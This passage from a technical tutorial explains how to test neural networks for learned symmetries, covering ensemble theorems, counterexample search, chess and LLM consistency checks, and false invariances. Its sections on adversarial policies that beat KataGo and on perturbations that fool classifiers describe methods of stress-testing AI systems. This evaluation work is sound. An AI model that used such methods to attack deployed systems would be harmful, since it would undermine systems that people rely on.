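### Averages over many networks

Two theorems appear to contradict these failures. Both concern ensembles, in which the user trains many networks from different random starting weights and averages their outputs. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, prove that if the training data contain every transformed copy of every example, an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant at every point in training and on every possible input, including inputs that look nothing like the training data.

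For an invariant output, the proof is short. The ensemble's prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training images:

f̄(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Rotating two images together doesn't change their similarity, so K(gx, xᵢ) = K(x, g⁻¹xᵢ). The image g⁻¹xᵢ is also in the training set, and it has the same weight aᵢ because rotating the training set leaves it unchanged. Rotating x therefore only reorders the terms of the sum.

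*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024) extends this to networks of ordinary width trained on randomly transformed examples. The theorem requires that the activation functions be equivariant under the group, that transforming the weights always produce a network the architecture allows, and that transforming the random starting weights leave their distribution unchanged.

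The proof pairs each network with a copy whose weights have been rotated. Rotating the image has the same effect on the output as rotating the weights in the opposite direction. Each set of starting weights is as likely as its rotated version, and training on augmented data favours neither, so the two remain equally likely throughout training. Averaging over all networks therefore includes averaging over all rotations.

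The average can have the symmetry even when the individual members don't. Network B from the opening example has a stray weight in one corner, but in another training run a stray weight is equally likely to appear in any other corner. Each network's score changes when a speck of ink moves between corners, but the average score over all possible runs does not.

Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a small grid of magnetic spins. Rotating the grid by a quarter turn does not change its energy. On grids unlike any in training, the outputs of single networks varied across a set of turns by 82 percent of a typical energy. The outputs of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8 percent.

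They also trained on pictures of clothing rotated by quarter turns and tested on handwritten digits, so every test class was new. Averaged over the course of training, a single network gave 80 percent of the rotated digits the same label as their unrotated versions, and an ensemble of 100 networks did so for 95 percent. Nordenfors and Flinth trained 1,000 small convolutional networks on rotated digits and tested them on grey photographs of animals and vehicles. The corresponding figure for that ensemble was 96 percent.

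With filters whose shape changes under a quarter turn, the architecture no longer allowed a rotated copy of each network. Agreement fell to 89 percent, and the KL divergence became about 16 times as large. The ensemble was still fairly consistent, which the theorem doesn't fully explain.

In the infinite-width limit, Gerken and Kessel bound how many networks an ensemble needs. For a single numerical output with variance Σ between networks, the average comes within δ of its ideal value with probability at least 1 − q if the number of networks M satisfies

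M > (2Σ/δ²) · ln(1 / (√π · q))

With a standard deviation of 0.1 across networks, a tolerance of 0.01 and q = 0.05, this requires 485 networks. If the standard deviation is 0.3, as it might be on unfamiliar inputs, it requires 4,363. Averaging one network's outputs over the four turns gives exact invariance to quarter turns with four evaluations.

The theorems assume that the training set contains every pose, so they don't conflict with the result for the missing upright 5. If a training set lacks one pose, rotating every image in it produces a different set, and the terms of the sum no longer match. Averaging over more networks can't fix this, because the kernel prediction that Perin and Deny analyse is already the average of an infinite ensemble. In the four-image example where the prediction has the wrong sign, that average is +1 for the digit's known pose and −1.51 for its missing one.

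The theorems are also consistent with the earlier finding that learned invariance deteriorates as digits blend into clothing, because that experiment measured individual networks, which the theorems don't cover.

### From common classes to rare ones

In real datasets, a few classes often have thousands of examples in all conditions, while many others have only a handful. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network learns invariances from the common classes and applies them to the rare ones.

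They used Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and cut it down to 7,864 training images, with 4,828 in the largest class and five in the smallest. They rotated each image once by a random angle, and made similar datasets by varying the background brightness or the stroke thickness instead. For each test image, they measured the KL divergence between the network's outputs before and after such a change.

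The divergence was higher in smaller classes for all three kinds of transformation, even though the transformations work the same way for every character. Showing the rare classes more often during training reduced the divergence but didn't remove the trend. To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues gave every class the same number of original images but gave larger classes more transformed copies of them. The trend remained, so it came mainly from how many transformations the network had seen in each class.

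This fits the explanation based on gaps. Five random angles leave an average gap of 72 degrees, whereas 4,828 leave an average gap of less than a tenth of a degree. The experiment shows that transfer was poor. Showing that there was no transfer would require comparing the rare classes with the same classes in a network that never saw the common ones. Saturation may also explain part of the trend, if the network is less sure of rare characters than of common ones.

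One remedy is to learn the transformation itself and apply it to every class. Zhou and colleagues trained a generative model to imitate the changes in brightness or stroke thickness without giving it the class labels, then used it to create new versions of the rare characters. This made the classifier more invariant on the rare classes and more accurate overall. They didn't try this with rotation, because they knew of no such model that had learned to rotate images. *LieAugmenter* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka, 2025) describes a method that learns continuous transformations, including rotations, while it trains the classifier. The method can't discover reflections, because no sequence of small changes leads from an image to its mirror image.

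### Pretrained models

Large pretrained models are harder to test this way because their training data may contain billions of images, and a tester can seldom find out which poses of an object those images include. Perin and Deny cite a 2025 comparison by Ollikka and colleagues in which humans beat leading image networks and most vision-language models at recognising objects in unusual poses. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model has a general rule, since a model that recognises an upside-down chair may have been trained on many photographs of upside-down chairs.

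A tester who can train such a model further can create a known gap by inventing new symbols. The tester trains the model on some symbols in every orientation and on others in only a few, then tests it on the missing orientations at several distances from the nearest one in training. The model can't have seen these symbols during pretraining, although it may have seen similar shapes. A control model with the same architecture but random starting weights would show how much of any success came from pretraining.

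## Searching for counterexamples

A random sample of orbits can miss a rare failure, so a tester who wants to find one has to choose inputs likely to cause it. A single pair of inputs that are related by the symmetry but get different outputs refutes a claim of exact invariance, and it may also show which rule the network follows.

### Searching within one orbit

If the orbit is small, the tester can run the network on every version in it. The post office needs four runs per scan, and a question with four answer options needs 24, one for each order of the options. Rotations by any angle and shifts by any distance give infinitely many versions, so the tester has to select some of them.

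*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared three ways of searching for counterexamples on image classifiers, allowing rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10 percent of the image's size.

1. *Grid search.* Combine 31 evenly spaced angles with five shifts in each direction, run all 775 versions and keep the worst.
2. *Worst of k.* Draw k random versions (they used ten) and keep the worst.
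3. *Gradient search.* Start from a random angle and shift, compute how the network's loss changes when each of them changes slightly, and take a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Repeat 200 times.

The table gives the accuracy that remained on MNIST digits, small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet).

| Version of each image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
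|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random version | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random versions | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On both sets of photographs, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy about as much as a single random draw. The grid includes the original image, so the fall from 99.3 to 26.0 percent means that the network read at least 73 percent of the digits correctly in their original form but misread some other version of each. These failures are unsurprising because the network had not trained on rotated digits. When photographs were given a black border wide enough to keep every part of the image in the frame, grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 15.4 percent on ImageNet, so missing parts of the image do not explain the failures on photographs.

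Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift to see why gradient search did so badly. The plots had many low peaks and, for digits, wide flat areas. Gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there, and in a flat area it has no slope to follow. Suppose a network misreads a certain digit only when it leans between 22 and 25 degrees. A gradient search that starts at 5 degrees, where the loss is flat, stays there. Ten random angles between −30 and 30 degrees include one in the failing range 40 percent of the time. A grid with a spacing of 2 degrees always includes one, because the failing range is 3 degrees wide.

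A grid can still miss failures that occur only in a range narrower than its spacing. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) checks for this by repeating part of the experiment on a finer grid. With 7,500 transformations, accuracy was only slightly lower than with the coarser grid. But the number of runs rises steeply with the number of parameters. With 31 values per parameter, three parameters require 29,791 runs per image, and six require about 888 million.

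### Searching over images as well

For quarter turns, covering the orbit is trivial and the hard part is finding the right image. The tester looks for an image x in the domain, a turn g and a class i that maximise

fᵢ(gx) − fᵢ(x)

If a gradient search uses the squared difference as its target, it can't start from an image that scores the same before and after turning, because the slope there is zero. The plain difference can still have a slope. For example, Network B, which has a stray weight of 5 in the top-left corner of its 90-degree template, gives a clean upright 8 and its quarter turn the same score. Darkening the top-right pixel of the upright image also darkens the top-left pixel of the turned image, where the stray weight is, so the plain difference grows at a rate of 5. The rate is zero for every other pixel, so a single gradient step locates a fault that random sampling could miss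 for thousands of scans.

Earlier work had found gradients reliable for changes to individual pixels. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that peaks and flat areas in the loss are such an obstacle for transformations because the search covers only a few parameters. It therefore makes sense to search transformations on a grid and use gradients for pixel changes.

The search has to stay inside the stated domain. If it can change all 784 pixels, it will often return a grey smear that would not appear on real mail. The post office's tester could instead limit the search to varying the pen's thickness, the digit's slant, and the position and darkness of up to three specks.

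### Equivalent chess positions

Chess has symmetries that anyone can check, even in positions that only a machine can evaluate well. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used these symmetries to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

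The chess engine Leela was tested on 200,000 generated positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or reflecting the board cannot change who is winning. It examined 400 continuations per evaluation, enough to play at a superhuman level. Its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent, or about 180 positions. When the two sides were exchanged in 400,000 positions from master games, the evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4 percent of cases.

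Random positions are an inefficient way to find the worst failures, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients.

1. Start with 1,000 random boards and score each by how much Leela's evaluation changes after a half turn.
2. Select boards with high scores.
3. Combine pairs of them by exchanging pieces.
4. Change each new board slightly, for example by moving a piece.
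5. Repeat for up to 20 generations, then start again with new boards.

With a stronger version of Leela and 50,000 positions per method, random search found differences above 0.75 in 0.01 percent of positions. Three runs of the genetic algorithm found them in 0.08 to 0.2 percent. The genetic algorithm found fewer small differences than random search because it concentrated on a few bad regions. Its percentages measure how well the search worked, not Leela's failure rate.

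Counterexamples are also easier to find when we know what a network relies on. Fluri and colleagues tested a network that judges human-rights cases. Its verdict should not depend on how the facts are worded. Rewording a random fact seldom changed the verdict, but rewording the fact the network gave the most attention reversed half of its findings of no violation.

More search by the chess program hides the network's errors. A position's value should barely change after the program plays the move it recommends, and Fluri and colleagues used this as another check to measure the effect of search. With no search, the evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 11.2 percent of positions, compared with 0.2 percent when the program searched 400 continuations and 0.03 percent when it searched 3,200. A tester therefore has to decide whether the claim is about the network or the whole program. Stockfish,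 another leading program, also failed all the checks in 2023. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later study by Martin and colleagues, which found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched more deeply.

Hu and colleagues tested six language models in late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models read each chess position in a standard notation that lists the pieces row by row. They evaluated 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated 180 degrees. Depending on the model, the two evaluations were within 300 centipawns (the value of three pawns) of each other for 1.6 to 10.6 percent of the pairs.

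The wrong answers suggest that the models misread the text, which is a more basic problem than a poor grasp of chess. In 1,324 of 3,000 answers about turned positions, the models wrongly described the position as illegal or impossible, and 818 of those answers claimed that one side had more than one king. A tester could check for misreading by describing the same turned boards in plain words. Hu and colleagues tried plain descriptions only on ordinary opening positions, where GPT-5.1 was consistent on 97.4 percent of pairs.

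Their test has other weaknesses. Only one of the six models reasoned before answering, each model ran only once on each input, and 223 of the 500 original positions allowed castling while their turned versions did not. DeepSeek's mean error on turned boards can also mislead, because it covers only 32 pairs. The other pairs contained a refusal to give a number or a claim of a forced win. A tester should report the number of such pairs separately.

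### A trained opponent in Go

A tester can also search by training a second network to make the first one fail, while keeping the first network's weights fixed. For the digits, the second network would propose images and receive a reward whenever the first gave different answers for two rotations of the same image. Unlike a grid search, the second network can learn a general method for producing failures.

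This approach revealed a weakness in KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go. In Go, a player captures a chain of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that wins by exploiting KataGo's mistakes with chains that close into a ring. According to the paper, the attack works even when KataGo examines up to ten million continuations per move. One of the researchers learned to play it without a computer and beat several superhuman programs, so the weakness isn't specific to one set of weights.

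This failure comes from a rule that works in ordinary play but fails on a shape that ordinary play rarely produces. Turning the board doesn't cause it, so it is not a failure of rotation symmetry. One plausible explanation is that the network judges a chain's safety by passing information from stone to stone. This works on a chain with two ends, but on a ring the information can return to where it started, and the network may count it twice. If so, the network should misjudge rings of many sizes and judge the chain correctly again as soon as someone cuts the ring.

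KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from the attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) then trained the attacker further, and it won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version. In February 2024 the developers added positions from that attack as well, but another attacker, using a larger and more oblong ring, won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version. These win rates are lower than the original attack achieved against the undefended program, so the training helped, but KataGo had clearly not learned to judge rings in general. The results stop in May 2024, so they don't show whether current versions have the same weakness.

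### The order of answer options

When someone reorders the options of a multiple-choice question, a language model should choose the same text under its new letter, but early models often did not. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who found accuracy gaps of roughly 13 to 75 percent between orders. They conjectured that order matters when a model is uncertain between its top two or three choices.

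Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested newer models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They placed the correct answer first in every question, then second, third and fourth. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, with extended thinking switched off.

| Model | Answer at once | The same, after five examples | Reason first | The same, after five examples |
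|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Large models usually did better than small ones, and brief reasoning usually helped, but there were large exceptions. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, compared with 2.2 for DeepSeek-V4. Li and colleagues conclude that models with extended thinking are almost immune, though their multiple-choice evidence for this comes from two DeepSeek models.

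Individual answers can change even when the overall rate barely does, because changes in opposite directions cancel. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test on social-bias questions with three options, where the model could also decline to choose. Using one fixed order of the options instead of all three rotations changed the overall rate of declining by only 0.21 points. But on 7.8 percent of questions, the model switched between declining and answering when the order changed.

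High accuracy limits how often a model can change its answer when the options are reordered. If it answers 98.8 percent of questions correctly in each of two orders, its choice can differ on at most 2.4 percent. Ku (2026) reports in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* that GPT-5 reached that accuracy on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. Shuffling the options had no meaningful effect on accuracy for any of the eight reasoning models Ku tested.

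A model can still have a preference for certain answer positions even if it seldom shows it. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the options of legal questions without the questions. The model chose the last option 45 percent of the time and the first only 7.7 percent. Its accuracy was 12.2 percent when the correct answer came first and 65 percent when it came last. Options without a question are outside the normal domain, so this doesn't refute a claim about complete questions, but it does give the tester a reason to search among questions that the model finds hard. *Bits or permutations?* cites a study by Tamba of four commercial models, which detected position bias only when accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95 percent.

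### Facts learned in one direction

A language model that can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, often cannot name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives this example of the "reversal curse", a failure to infer "B is A" from "A is B". Earlier research had found this failure in models of every size.

The symmetry here exchanges the two names and replaces the relation with its inverse, so that "mother of" becomes "child of". Exchanging the names alone isn't enough, because "every dog is an animal" doesn't imply "every animal is a dog", and a model is right to reject the second sentence. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that a careless test can reward a model for accepting sentences like the second one.

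The model may fail because it hasn't learned that the relations are inverses, or because it has been trained to predict B after A but never A after B. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separates these explanations by controlling which facts a model sees during training. Training on both word orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions, which supports the second explanation, and the model's grasp of inverse relations was not the problem.

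Other changes to training also help. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate from nearly zero to 50 percent by changing its training data. But better answers don't imply that the model stores a single fact it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models whose training had reduced the reversal curse and found signs of two separate entries, one for each direction. Such a model resembles Network B with accurate templates, since it behaves symmetrically without having a symmetric mechanism.

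These experiments don't show how often the leading models of 2026 fail. To find out, a tester could teach such a model invented facts in one direction and ask about them in the other, much like the test of image models with invented symbols.

### From one failure to a diagnosis

An input found by search usually has many features that don't contribute to the failure. Suppose the search finds a smudged 8, written with a thick pen and surrounded by 16 specks, for which Network B scores one turn much higher than the others. The tester simplifies the input by removing half the specks, cleaning the smudge or thinning the strokes, and keeps each change if the failure remains. If a single speck is responsible, halving finds it in four steps. The result is a clean 8 with one speck to its upper right.

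The next step is to propose a rule and predict where else the network will fail. If any speck in a blank corner upsets the network, it should fail for all four corners. If the cause is a stray weight in the top-left corner of the 90-degree template, only a speck to the upper right of the upright digit should matter. Suppose a clean 8 scores 20 on the matching template in each orientation, and 12 on the 90-degree template when the digit is in a different orientation. A quarter turn moves the upper-right speck to the top left and the digit into line with the 90-degree template, so the stray weight raises the score from 20 to 25. With the speck in any other corner, the stray weight can raise a score only from 12 to 17, which is still below the matching template's 20 and changes nothing. An upper-right speck half as dark should raise the score to 22.5.

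The tester then checks these predictions on other 8s, including cases where the supposed rule should not fail. Failures in all four corners would refute the stray-weight explanation, even though it accounts for the original case. Tests of language models require another control, because a model's answers can vary even when the question stays the same. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same forecasting questions repeatedly and found that this variation explained less than 20 percent of the large disagreements between reworded questions.

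Once the explanation holds up, the tester can retrain the network on the failures and search again. *How intelligent are convolutional neural networks?* (Yan and Zhou, 2017) is an early example. Yan and Zhou trained a network on 8,000 images of random shapes to decide whether an image has matching left and right halves. The network scored 99.9 percent on new images of the same kind.

Yan and Zhou then altered the training images to reverse every label, erasing part of one half of each symmetric image and copying one half of each asymmetric image onto the other. A network that had learned to compare the halves should have classified the new images accurately, but accuracy fell to 81.3 percent. All the errors were on asymmetric images, 37 percent of which the network classified as symmetric. They added the misleading images to the training set, trained a new network and made harder images by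 resizing one half or adding small shapes. Accuracy was 90.9 percent in this second round and 98.4 percent in a third. A fourth network, trained on 40,000 images, scored 99.6 percent on the third round's misleading images and 100 percent on simple arrangements of new shapes.

The pattern of errors suggests the rule "the two halves look roughly alike", which would fail on small differences. The last network's remaining errors involved fine details. Yan and Zhou take this as evidence that it never learned the concept, and note that 13 of 15 people learned it, 12 of them from at most 64 examples. The evidence is weaker for the last network than for the first, because people working quickly also missed small asymmetries. The last network may have compared the halves correctly but at too low a resolution.

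Retraining works best when it includes a good search for counterexamples. Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random versions of each training image and trained on the one the network handled worst. Under grid search, this method reached 69.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.9 percent for ordinary augmentation. On ImageNet it reached 52.8 percent, compared with 32.9 percent. Training took about six times as long as usual.

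A repair can also leave related faults in place or make them worse. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, large contradictions between the two fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent of cases, but those between reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. The second search should therefore include other transformations, and it should use failures the tester kept out of the retraining. It should also adapt to the new network instead of replaying the old cases, because attackers kept beating KataGo after each repair.

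### What an unsuccessful search is worth

If the tester runs every member of a finite orbit and finds no disagreement, the network is invariant on that orbit. Testing a grid of angles covers only those angles, unless the tester also knows how fast the output can change between them. Suppose a probability can change by at most 0.01 per degree and the grid points are 2 degrees apart. Every angle is then within 1 degree of a grid point, so the largest change at any angle is at most 0.01 more than the largest change measured on the grid.

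Other searches give no such guarantee. They don't bound the failure rate either, since the rule for clean orbits applies only to random samples. Gradient search, for example, can miss many failures. An ImageNet classifier trained with random rotations and shifts had an accuracy of 65.96 percent on the original images and 66.05 percent after gradient search, but grid search reduced it to 32.9 percent.

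A tester can measure how well a search finds faults by planting some. For example, the tester could make 50 copies of the network, add a stray corner weight to each and count how many the search finds. If the tester starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the real network has such a fault, and the search finds 45 of the planted faults but none in the real network, the chance falls to about 9 percent. If the search finds only 10 of the planted faults and none in the real network, the chance is still about 44 percent. The calculation assumes that a real fault would be about as hard to find as the planted ones, and it does not cover kinds of fault that the tester didn't think to plant.

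## Detecting invariances the network should not have

To detect a false invariance such as Network C's ink rule, we have to compare inputs whose correct answers differ. Comparing rotated copies of a digit can't expose it.

A test for a symmetry therefore has two sides. The network should merge equivalent inputs, and it should separate inputs that have different right answers. If o(x) is the right answer for x, this means

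f(gx) = f(x) for every g in the group

f(x) ≠ f(x′) whenever o(x) ≠ o(x′)

A network can pass or fail on each side, which gives four outcomes.

| | Separates inputs with different answers | Merges some of them |
|---|---|---|
| Merges equivalent inputs | Network A with an accurate template | Network C |
| Splits some equivalent inputs | Network B with a stray corner weight | Network C with a stray corner weight |

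The bottom-left outcome is possible only if the output contains more than the label. With nine labels for nine digits, a network that never gives two different digits the same label has exactly one label for each digit, so it must give a digit the same label however the digit is turned. Scores and hidden activations can change as a digit is turned and still distinguish it from the other digits.

A network can pass tests for both missing and excessive invariance and still give wrong answers. For example, a network that labels every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3 correctly groups images of the same digit and separates the two digits, but gets every label wrong.

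Testing for invariances the network should not have requires labels, because someone has to know that the right answer has changed. A tester who suspects that the network relies on a particular cue can check with two inputs that share the cue but have different right answers, such as a thick 1 and a thin 8 with the same total ink. To find rules that nobody thought of, the tester needs a method that can detect ignored changes without starting from a suspected cue.

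### Changing the picture while the output stays fixed

Every classifier discards information. The plain perceptrons that Moskalev and colleagues trained had 1,296 input pixels and 128 units in the first layer, so there were at least 1,168 independent ways of changing the pixel values that did not affect anything the network computed. Most of these changes may be harmless, but the tester wants to know whether any of them turns one digit into another.

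Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define an invariance-based adversarial example as an input x* that has a different right answer from x although some part of the network responds to both in the same way:

G(x*) = G(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

Here G can be the label, the logits or the activations of a hidden layer. Finding such inputs usually takes a search, but Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this by building a network that can also run backwards. It has as many outputs as inputs, of which the first few are the logits and the rest are not used by the classifier.

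1. Run image A through the network and keep its logits.
2. Run image B through the network and keep the ignored outputs.
3. Put the two together and run the network backwards to get a new image.

The new image had exactly A's logits but looked like B, for both digits and photographs. The network's ability to run backwards did not cause this. On photographs, the network's error rate was 29.5 percent, within the 24.7 to 30.4 percent range of three standard networks, and a gradient search produced the same kind of image, with approximately equal logits, for a standard network that can't run backwards.

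Jacobsen and colleagues also used a task with an exact symmetry. The network has to classify points in 100 dimensions by whether they lie on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10. Only the distance from the centre matters, so every rotation about the centre preserves the right answer. The network reached 100 percent accuracy, but the researchers could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction.

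Suppose, for example, that a network squares the first 40 coordinates, adds them up and answers "outer" if the sum exceeds 4. The sum is at most 1 for an inner point and about 40 for a typical outer point, so the rule classifies almost every random point correctly. Take an inner point whose first 40 squares add up to 0.4 and whose other 60 add up to 0.6. Stretching the other 60 coordinates by a factor of 12.9 moves the point to the outer sphere, but the sum is still 0.4, so the network wrongly answers "inner". The rule also breaks the rotation symmetry, since a random rotation of the stretched point would raise the sum to about 40. But a tester who rotates random points would almost never see the label change.

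Jacobsen and colleagues attribute unwanted invariances to the cross-entropy loss, because it does not train a network to use further evidence once a few features predict the label. To demonstrate this, they added a single pixel to each training digit, in a position that indicated the class, and left it out of the test images. A standard network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8 percent of the test images.

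Their remedy adds a second classifier, trained to predict the digit from the ignored outputs, and trains the main network to make that prediction fail. This pushes information about the digit into the logits. With the new loss, the invertible network's error rate on the single-pixel test fell from 57.1 to 34.7 percent, and swapping the ignored outputs of two ordinary digits changed the writing style but not the digit. So a network doesn't have to be this invariant, although 34.7 percent is still a high error rate on clean digits.

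### When robustness training goes too far

Engineers sometimes train networks to ignore small changes, because changes people can't see often alter the label a network assigns. Adversarial training finds the most damaging small change to each training image and teaches the network to keep its answer despite that change. The altered image must usually stay within a fixed distance of the original, set for example by limiting how many pixels can change or how much any one pixel can change.

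Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that no choice of this distance can rule out both kinds of error. Suppose that altering 20 pixels turns a certain 3 into a 5, while a slight shift alters 100 pixels but leaves it a 3. If a network reads the original 3 correctly and keeps its answer under any alteration of up to 100 pixels, it must read the 5 as a 3. If it is trained to keep its answer only for alterations of up to 19 pixels, it may still misread the shifted 3.

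The argument assumes that a given image is closer to some image with a different correct label than to some image with the same label. This is clearly true of pixel distances. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance without this defect is as hard as the classification task itself, because with such a distance, one could classify each image by its nearest labelled example.

The trade-off is between the two guarantees that can be based on a distance limit. A network can still avoid both of the two errors, since a perfect classifier makes neither. The argument also doesn't apply to a guarantee about a real symmetry, because the orbit of the 3 under shifts contains the shifted 3 but not the 5.

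In one experiment, a program altered each of 100 MNIST test digits towards the nearest training image of another class, after trying small shifts and rotations of that training image. Forty people then labelled the altered and unaltered digits. When the program changed as few pixels as possible, at least 70 percent of the labellers agreed on a new digit in 55 of the 100 cases, and the successful alterations changed 26 pixels on average. On the altered images that changed people's answers, an undefended network gave the new answer 80 percent of the time. Three networks built to resist perturbations did so 38, 47 and 58 percent of the time.

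One network's designers had proved that, for 87 percent of the test digits, it would keep giving the original, correct label as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the program's 100 alterations within that limit, the network kept the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time. The proof was sound, but some changes within the limit alter which digit people see, and the network was guaranteed to ignore those too.

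Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such a network can still score well on ordinary digits because tidy datasets contain cues that are both predictive and very hard to disturb. Their example is the number of bright pixels, which is fairly good evidence for an 8 in MNIST but presumably poor evidence in handwriting in general. This cue is close to Network C's rule. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data reduced the problem, but networks trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

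The experiments cover only MNIST because researchers could not yet make networks strongly robust on harder images. Still, anyone who trains for invariance has reason to run this check, since the invariance penalty described earlier also lowered the networks' maximum sensitivity to changes in general.

### Metamers

In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues apply the idea to hidden layers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They run a natural image through a network and record the activations at one layer. Then they start from random noise and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until it produces almost the same activations. Everything after that layer depends only on those activations, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the original.

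They accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than two random images' activations match each other, and only if the network gave it the same label as the original. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For ten standard image networks, people recognised metamers from later layers less often, and did little better than guessing on those from the latest layers. The same happened with networks trained without labels and with networks that recognise spoken words.

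Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, and their failures predicted people's. This suggests that many of the invariances are specific to one network and not required by the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this interpretation, because it found that metamers matching several networks at once can be recognisable even when the match is at a late layer.

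A noisy metamer is limited evidence of a false invariance, for two reasons. First, noise has no correct label, so giving it the same output as a cat isn't strictly a false invariance, and it lies outside the domain of any claim about scanned digits. Jacobsen's swapped images are stronger evidence because people can name what they show. Second, the search method determines which of the many matching images turns up, so one unrecognisable metamer shows that such a match is possible but is little evidence of what the layer usually ignores. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search for matching images as far as possible from the original. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised metamers, even though the metamers were closer to the original.

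Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, though never fully so. In the digit experiments it seemed to have the opposite effect, as robust networks ignored more changes that matter. Tramèr and colleagues, who knew of a similar result for internal features, point out that the two measurements differ. The digit experiments measure how small changes to the input affect the final label, whereas a metamer matches the original at a hidden layer and may differ from it by any amount. A report of false invariance should therefore state the layer and the permitted changes.

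For the post office, a useful search would start from a real 3 and move its pixels towards a 5 while keeping all nine probabilities within 0.02 of their original values. If people read the result as a 5, the network has a false invariance inside the stated domain.

### A word-order symmetry that English lacks

"The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. A rule that only checks whether the second sentence reuses the words of the first is exactly invariant to reordering the words, even though reordering them can change the meaning of an English sentence.

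The word-overlap rule matters because it works well on ordinary data for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The HANS test set separates the rule from a grasp of grammar by including both sentence pairs where word overlap gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) tested 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same inference dataset, MNLI, differing only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on new MNLI examples, but their scores varied much more on HANS, where guessing gives 50 percent.

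| First sentence | Second sentence | Does it follow? | Lowest and highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | No | 0% and 66% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | Yes | 99% and 100% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | No | 0% and 4% |

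The passive sentences show why the test needs both sides. The middle row alone would suggest that all 100 copies understand the passive voice, but the bottom row shows that they accept the opposite conclusion just as readily. A test set made only of pairs whose conclusion doesn't follow would have the reverse weakness, because a model could pass it by rejecting everything.

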